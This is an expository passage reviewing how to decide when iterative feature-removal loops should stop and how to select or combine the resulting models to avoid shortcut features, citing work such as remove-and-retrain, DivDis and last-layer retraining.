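The chance-level rule of iterative nullspace projection is the most dependable of the rules in its own setting, because training a linear classifier is a convex problem with no poor local solutions. If the classifier has enough data and still does no better than chance, little linearly readable information is left, although nonlinear information may remain.

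Deep networks don't offer the same assurance, because they can fail when training goes badly and can appear to succeed by memorizing the labels. Yunis trained a four-layer network to zero training error on CIFAR-10 photographs with randomly assigned labels. In his MNIST-CIFAR sequence, training error stayed near zero in every round, so it could not indicate when the predictive features had run out.

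Yunis's method can't continue once the number of rounds times the number of directions removed per round exceeds the rank of a weight matrix (the number of independent directions it can use). His hidden layers had room for about 85 rounds, and layers twice as wide would have room for about 170. The limit therefore depends on the size of the network, not on the data. Yunis stopped at 50 rounds, before the hidden layers reached it.

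His random-label experiment suggests a better signal. The middle layers of the network trained on true labels had a low *effective rank*, meaning they relied on few directions, while those of the network trained on random labels had a much higher one. A sharp rise in effective rank in a late round might therefore mean that the network has begun to memorize. But harder features could also need more directions, and the blocked directions limit the rank, so the signal would need testing on a sequence with known features.

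### Images with most of their pixels removed

The rules above assume that accuracy drops once a modest number of predictive features have been used up, but image data can stay predictive for much longer. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a procedure called *remove-and-retrain*. The researchers ranked the pixels of every image by estimated importance, replaced the top share with the average colour, and trained a network from scratch on the altered images. They repeated this for several shares between 10% and 90%, with five training runs for each setting.

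A ResNet-50 retrained on ImageNet images with 90% of the pixels replaced at random still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% for one trained and tested on intact images. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. A network trained on intact images scored only 0.5% on the altered ones, so much of the drop in a test without retraining occurs because the altered images differ from the training images. The retrained network's accuracy indicates how much information is left.

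A loop that blocked a new 5% of the pixels in each round would have blocked 90% after 18 rounds. If it chose those pixels no better than at random, the 19th model could still be right more than 60% of the time. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so each model could recognize the same objects from a different sample of pixels, and the 19th model's accuracy would not show that the data held 19 separate features.

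The result also casts doubt on stopping rules that rely on explanations. Hooker and colleagues found that plain input gradients and two other common methods identified informative pixels no better than a random ranking did. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. Hooker and colleagues used much larger networks than Ross and colleagues did, so the finding doesn't show that the masks in find-another-explanation were poor. But it does mean that such masks need to be compared with random masks of the same size.

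*Remove-and-retrain* also has weaknesses. If several inputs carry exactly the same information, accuracy may stay flat until all of them are gone and then fall sharply. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that, for three of the ranking methods it tested on CIFAR-10, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. It also found that smoothing another method's importance map improved that method's score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test favours blurry maps. One likely reason is that a blurry map removes whole patches, while a scattered one leaves neighbours that can stand in for the missing pixels. The number of blocked pixels is therefore a poor measure of how much information a loop has blocked.

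Some of the remaining patterns predict the label but mean nothing to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues call these *non-robust features*. They made changes to images that people would barely notice but that caused an existing network to predict a different class, then labelled each image with that class. A new network trained on these images, whose labels looked wrong to people, still classified ordinary test images much better than chance. A sequential loop could keep finding patterns like these for many rounds. Accuracy on held-out images from the same source would not expose them, because they predict the label there too.

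### Forty sets of genes

The closest real-data test of how long such a loop can continue comes from genetics. In *Iterative feature removal yields highly discriminative pathways*, O’Hara, Wang and colleagues (2013) trained a linear classifier that uses as few genes as possible, deleted the genes it chose, and trained another on the rest. Each round removed about 30 genes. In one dataset, the task was to use the activity of 12,023 genes in the blood to tell whether people exposed to influenza had symptoms. In another, it was to distinguish two kinds of cancer in lung tissue.

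| | Influenza | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 51 | 32 |
| Test samples | 57 | 149 |
| Sets of genes with similar accuracy | about 40 | about 30 |
| Genes in those sets | about 1,200 | about 900 |

Training accuracy stayed perfect for the first 200 or so rounds, long after test accuracy had begun to decline. With so many genes and so few samples, a straight boundary can usually separate the classes whatever the labels are. Even if all 12,023 genes were coin flips with no connection to the illness, about 28 of them would match the label in at least 36 of the 51 training samples, and those 28 would not help predict the illness in new people.

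Test accuracy was a better guide, but it was noisy. The 57 influenza test samples came from 19 people, each measured at three times. Even if the samples were independent, an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of about four points. O'Hara and colleagues therefore advise against a hard threshold and look at a rolling average over rounds. For their detailed analysis, they kept the 40 rounds before accuracy began to decline consistently, and they warn that 40 is not a sharp cutoff.

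The lung data show why the baseline matters. Near the end of the sequence, test accuracy suddenly rose although training accuracy had fallen, because the classifier had begun to assign nearly every sample to one of the two cancers, which made up about 89% of the test samples. Compared with a 50% baseline, this accuracy would have looked like evidence of a strong new set of genes.

The 40 influenza sets also overlapped in biological function. O'Hara and colleagues grouped their genes into 12 selected biological pathways. Genes that respond to interferon, a signal the body releases during viral infection, appeared in half of the rounds. All 12 pathways had contributed at least one gene by round 6, and later rounds mostly added genes from pathways already represented, although pathways outside the selection may have first appeared later.

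Those later rounds were worth running for biologists because they identified more of the genes in each pathway, and classifiers built on the listed genes of a single pathway reached between 82.5% and 93.0% accuracy. For someone looking for models that rely on different pathways, six rounds may have been enough to reach all 12.

### What a sound test would need

A test of whether to keep a new model has to use held-out data, because training accuracy can stay perfect long after the useful features are gone. Loss can also show an improvement that accuracy misses. In pooled ColoredMNIST, the best possible predictor has an average loss of about 0.42 if it uses only colour and about 0.35 if it uses both colour and shape. Both predictors are right 85% of the time, because shape changes only the confidence of the best guess. If the first model learned colour and the second learned shape, a user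 who combined their features and looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second model had added nothing.

Held-out loss doesn't help decide when to stop on MNIST-CIFAR, because the digit already predicts every label and the photograph can't improve on it. The new model has to be judged on its own, by whether it beats a baseline on held-out images without using the digit.

The baseline should include the accuracy of always guessing the most common class and the results of two control runs. The first trains the same network under the same block on shuffled labels, which shows how high its held-out accuracy can get by luck. The second blocks as many randomly chosen pixels or directions as the original block covers. If the second run also fails, the block has probably made training too hard in general, and the failure is only weak evidence about whether useful features remain.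 The user can then train for longer, collect more data or weaken the penalty before stopping.

Repeating each round with different random seeds is just as important, because a single run can mislead in either direction. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation between runs was about 10 points in the first and third rounds. Detecting a five-point difference at twice its standard error would take about 32 runs of each round, but Zhang and colleagues used only five. Few users can train a large network that many times, so small differences between late rounds will often remain unresolved.

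The test also has to show that the new model uses different content, which a different mask, different weights or a different set of genes doesn't guarantee. When the candidate features are known, the swap test that Yunis ran on MNIST-CIFAR checks this directly. It also shows that a user who stopped after a few rounds, when every new model still relied on the digit, would have missed the photograph.

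When the features are unknown, one can fit a linear layer on the earlier models' features and check whether adding the new model's features improves held-out loss more than adding those of an ordinary network trained from another random seed. This comparison matters because combining features from separately trained networks often helps even without blocking. If the new model does no better, blocking was not worthwhile in that round. A single such result can be due to chance, so it is safer to run a few more rounds and stop only when the decline persists, as O'Hara and colleagues did.

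## Choosing one model from the set or combining them

The loop produces several models that predict well but doesn't identify the one that uses the intended feature. Held-out data from the training source can't identify it either, because models that use the shortcut also score well on that data. The user needs information from another source, or has to assume which round found the intended feature.

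### Showing the models to an expert

Ross and colleagues meant an expert to choose one model from the set. Their motivating example is a model that estimated how likely pneumonia patients were to return to hospital. Hospitals had given patients with asthma better care, so the model learned to rate them as lower risk. A doctor who saw this rule would reject the model, however accurate it was on past records.

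Other rules are harder to judge. On 20 Newsgroups, the network linked "church" with the Christianity group, which makes sense, and "edu" with the atheism group, which doesn't. It also linked "freedom" with atheism and "friends" with Christianity, links that Ross and colleagues call debatable.

The expert also depends on the tool that explains the model. On Iris-Cancer, accuracy fell when the flower measurements were removed, so the network relied on them. But LIME, a tool that varies an input and fits a simple model to the network's outputs, identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. An expert who used LIME alone could have approved the model.

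Heat maps, which highlight the regions behind a prediction, can make the choice easy if the features occupy different places. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) used them to compare two models on a single MNIST-CIFAR image. One model responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, so anyone who knew that the photograph mattered could choose between them. In ordinary ColoredMNIST, colour and shape share the same pixels, so a heat map could look the same for a model that uses colour and one that uses shape. Chen and colleagues drew their heat maps for a version of that task with the colour in a separate patch in the corner.

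### A few labels where the models disagree

Ross and colleagues also suggested labelling the examples on which the models disagree. DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turns this into a procedure. Its models are output heads on one shared network that trains them all together, but the selection step works equally well on models trained in sequence:

1. Run every model on unlabelled inputs from the new setting.
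2. For each input, add up the differences |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)| over all pairs of models.
3. Have a person label the *m* inputs with the largest totals (16 by default).
4. Keep the model that is right most often on those inputs.

When two models disagree in a two-class problem, exactly one is right, so labels for the examples they disagree on can show which model is better. Suppose that the unlabelled MNIST-CIFAR images pair digits and photographs at random, so the digit model is right on 50% of them. If the photograph model is right on 75%, whatever the digit, the two disagree on half of the images, and the photograph model is right on 75% of those. Choosing the model that is right on more of the labelled disagreements picks the better one 75% of the time with one label, 90% with five and 98% with fifteen. Labelling images at random would take about twice as many labels, because the models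 agree on half of the images.

Lee and colleagues found that a single label was enough to choose a model on MNIST-CIFAR. Their method first labels the inputs on which the models disagree most, where both are confident. The better model may be right more often on these inputs, but they can be unusual, so accuracy on them is a poor estimate of the chosen model's overall performance.

A longer sequence of models needs only a few more labels. If the best of *N* models is more accurate than every other by at least Δ, a standard bound on the chance of picking a wrong one from *m* random labels is

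(*N* − 1) · exp(−*m*Δ²/2)

For Δ = 0.25, the bound puts this chance below 5% with 96 labels for two models and 167 labels for ten. The bound is conservative, as the example above shows, but the number of labels it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

Choosing a model can't help if no model in the set uses the right feature. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training image. Two independently trained models reached 34.8% accuracy on the worst group, and choosing between them with labels raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads. On Camelyon17 it reached 90.4% at the new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also use unlabelled images.

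### Validation on shifted data

A labelled validation set from another source also works if the shortcut fails there. Without one, the user can compare the models across several training sets. On ColoredMNIST, the colour model is more accurate than the shape model on both training sets, but its accuracy differs between them, while the shape model's doesn't. Choosing by average accuracy or by the lower of the two scores therefore selects the colour model. Choosing by the smallest difference in accuracy selects the shape model, but this rule needs a minimum accuracy, because it would otherwise accept a model that guesses at random. It also fails when a shortcut is equally reliable in every training set.

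Validation scores are more useful when the features are good. On Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues applied three methods that penalize differences between training sets to ordinary features and to frozen Bonsai features. As the penalty's strength changed, test accuracy varied erratically with ordinary features but smoothly with Bonsai features. Validation accuracy also predicted test accuracy much better with Bonsai features.

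### Assuming that the second model is right

Some methods avoid selection by training exactly two models and keeping the second. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model, then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Learning from Failure also uses a first model to find the hard examples for a second. In effect, both assume that the easiest feature is the shortcut and the next easiest is the intended one.

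That holds on ColoredMNIST because its designers built it that way. Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption by changing the noise levels so that shape became the better predictor. They compared PI (Predict then Interpolate), another method meant to learn the second-easiest feature, with methods that start from frozen Bonsai features.

| Method | ColoredMNIST | Shape more predictive than colour |
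|---|---|---|
| PI | 70.9 ± 0.3% | 51.0 ± 4.7% |
| Bonsai features, ordinary training of the last layer | 35.6 ± 1.2% | 71.7 ± 0.7% |
| Bonsai features, six methods for shifted data | 68.4% to 70.4% | 71.9% to 84.0% |

PI fell to chance on the easier dataset, where ordinary training of the last layer does well. A model that relied only on colour would have scored far below chance, so PI probably learned a mixture. Zhang and colleagues didn't run Just Train Twice or Learning from Failure on the reversed data, but in both methods the first model would also use shape, and extra weight on its mistakes would push the second towards colour.

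Longer sequences have the same problem. FeAT's second model performed poorly on the reversed data, and Yunis's second model on MNIST-CIFAR still relied on the digit.

Two-stage methods also need more information than they appear to, because researchers usually tune how strongly to weight the first model's mistakes on validation data that mark which examples go against the shortcut. Lee and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy with and without these group labels for tuning.

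| Method | Waterbirds, with group labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Without group labels, the two-stage methods lose 24 to 53 points, so much of their success comes from the validation labels rather than the assumption about the second feature. DivDis barely needs the group labels, but its result on CelebA is poor with or without them.

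### Merging the features and refitting the last layer

Picking one model discards what the others learned. Merging their features avoids that loss, but still leaves the choice of how much weight to give each feature in the last layer.

Training models in sequence may be unnecessary if the last layer determines which features a model relies on. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training already learns the intended features but gives them too little weight. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network as usual, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and its last column shows results for a method that trains the whole network with group labels. In MultiNLI, the task is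 to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "no" are the shortcut.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Refitting one layer nearly matches or beats training the whole network. But some of the features come from ImageNet, on which the image networks had already trained, rather than from ordinary training on the task. Without ImageNet pretraining, the refitted Waterbirds model reached only 53.9%, while the CelebA model still reached 85.0%. Features from ImageNet alone gave 88.7% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result therefore depends more on ImageNet than on ordinary training on 4,800 bird pictures, and CelebA is better evidence for the argument.

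Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar view using data from several sources. They trained a network on some sources, froze its features, and fitted a linear classifier using labels from the test source as well as the training sources, which they call "cheating". This classifier beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15%, and usually came close to a whole network trained with the same extra labels. ImageNet features without further training did not do well, so ordinary training on the task had helped.

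The "cheating" result shows that a good last layer exists for these features, but not how to find it without labels from the new source. To do that, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed rescaling the features of each training source to have the same mean and covariance, then fitting one classifier to all of them. This method did as well as earlier methods or better.

Refitting a layer also takes more labels than choosing between finished models. On fully correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, Lee and colleagues found that DivDis with 4 labels beat Deep Feature Reweighting with 128. However, DivDis had also trained on unlabelled images in which the shortcut fails, so it had more than those 4 labels to learn from.

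### Camelyon17 and FMoW with a refitted layer

Zhang and colleagues replied to Rosenfeld and colleagues with results on Camelyon17. Three methods that fit only the last layer reached 69.6% on frozen ordinary features and about 78% on frozen Bonsai features. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the ordinary features were not rich enough, but none of these last layers was trained on labels from the new hospital.

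Chen and colleagues later refit the last layer on ordinary, Bonsai and FeAT features, using suitable labels. Camelyon17 has no validation set without the shortcut, so they split its training and test data at random, which means the new layer was trained on labels from the new hospital. Each row uses the dataset's own measure, and the second column shows results for ordinary features with an ordinary last layer.

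| Dataset | Not refitted | Ordinary, refitted | Bonsai, refitted | FeAT, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.30 | 95.14 ± 1.96 | 95.17 ± 0.18 | 95.28 ± 0.19 |
| CivilComments | 55.53 | 77.34 ± 0.50 | 77.07 ± 0.85 | 77.34 ± 0.59 |
| FMoW | 33.58 | 41.96 ± 1.90 | 43.26 ± 0.82 | 43.54 ± 1.26 |
| iWildCam | 28.22 | 23.15 ± 0.24 | 21.36 ± 0.41 | 23.54 ± 0.52 |
| Amazon | 51.11 | 48.00 ± 0.00 | 46.67 ± 0.00 | 49.33 ± 0.00 |

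On Camelyon17, the refit gains 21 points and the sequential methods add almost nothing more. The ordinary features already contained the information, so Bonsai's advantage in the 2022 experiments came from making that information easier to use without labels from the new hospital. That advantage disappeared when Chen and colleagues reran the comparison. On FMoW, FeAT adds 1.6 points, less than the spread between runs with ordinary features. On iWildCam and Amazon, the refit lowers the score regardless of which features are used, so refitting isn't a safe default.

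Not all the extra features are useful, either. To measure how much misleading information the features hold, Chen and colleagues trained a linear layer to predict which source each example came from. On FMoW, it scored 56.2% with ordinary features, 58.6% with Bonsai and 57.7% with FeAT.

### Where ordinary training does leave a feature out

Refitting the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this failure with images whose top half is an easy digit and whose bottom half determines the label. They trained networks from random weights, then refitted the last layer on images in which the two halves were unrelated. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the original training images, the refitted layer could use the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone.

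When the digit always matched the label, the result depended on what the bottom half showed. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a control network trained on the digits alone. Refitting its last layer gave 92.5% when the bottom half was a second, harder digit, 92.1% when it was clothing, and 61.4% when it was a CIFAR-10 photograph. The network trained on whole images clearly beat the control only with the second digit (99%). It did about as well as the control with clothing and photographs, so there is little sign that ordinary training had taught it anything about those halves. The photograph version, MNIST-CIFAR, is the clearest failure because the control's features are also nearly useless for photographs.

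The damage grows with the strength of the shortcut. In a five-class task with coloured digits, a refitted network reached 91.6% on the worst group when colour matched the class in 95% of training images, and 77.3% when it matched in all of them. Networks trained without the colour shortcut reached 94.5%. Ordinary training therefore loses little as long as some examples contradict the shortcut. Bonsai and FeAT also need such examples. Blocking by gradient, projection or disagreement helps most when none exist.

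Refitting can also fall short on data messier than the benchmarks. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested Deep Feature Reweighting on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Yunis's 2026 thesis gives newer evidence that ordinary training leaves out useful features. His linear probe on CIFAR-100, which is a last layer refitted with labels for the new task, did better on networks trained in sequence with the CKA penalty than on independently trained ones. Yunis's networks had trained on only ten classes, while Chen and colleagues used full datasets, which may be why Chen and colleagues' refits gained so little.
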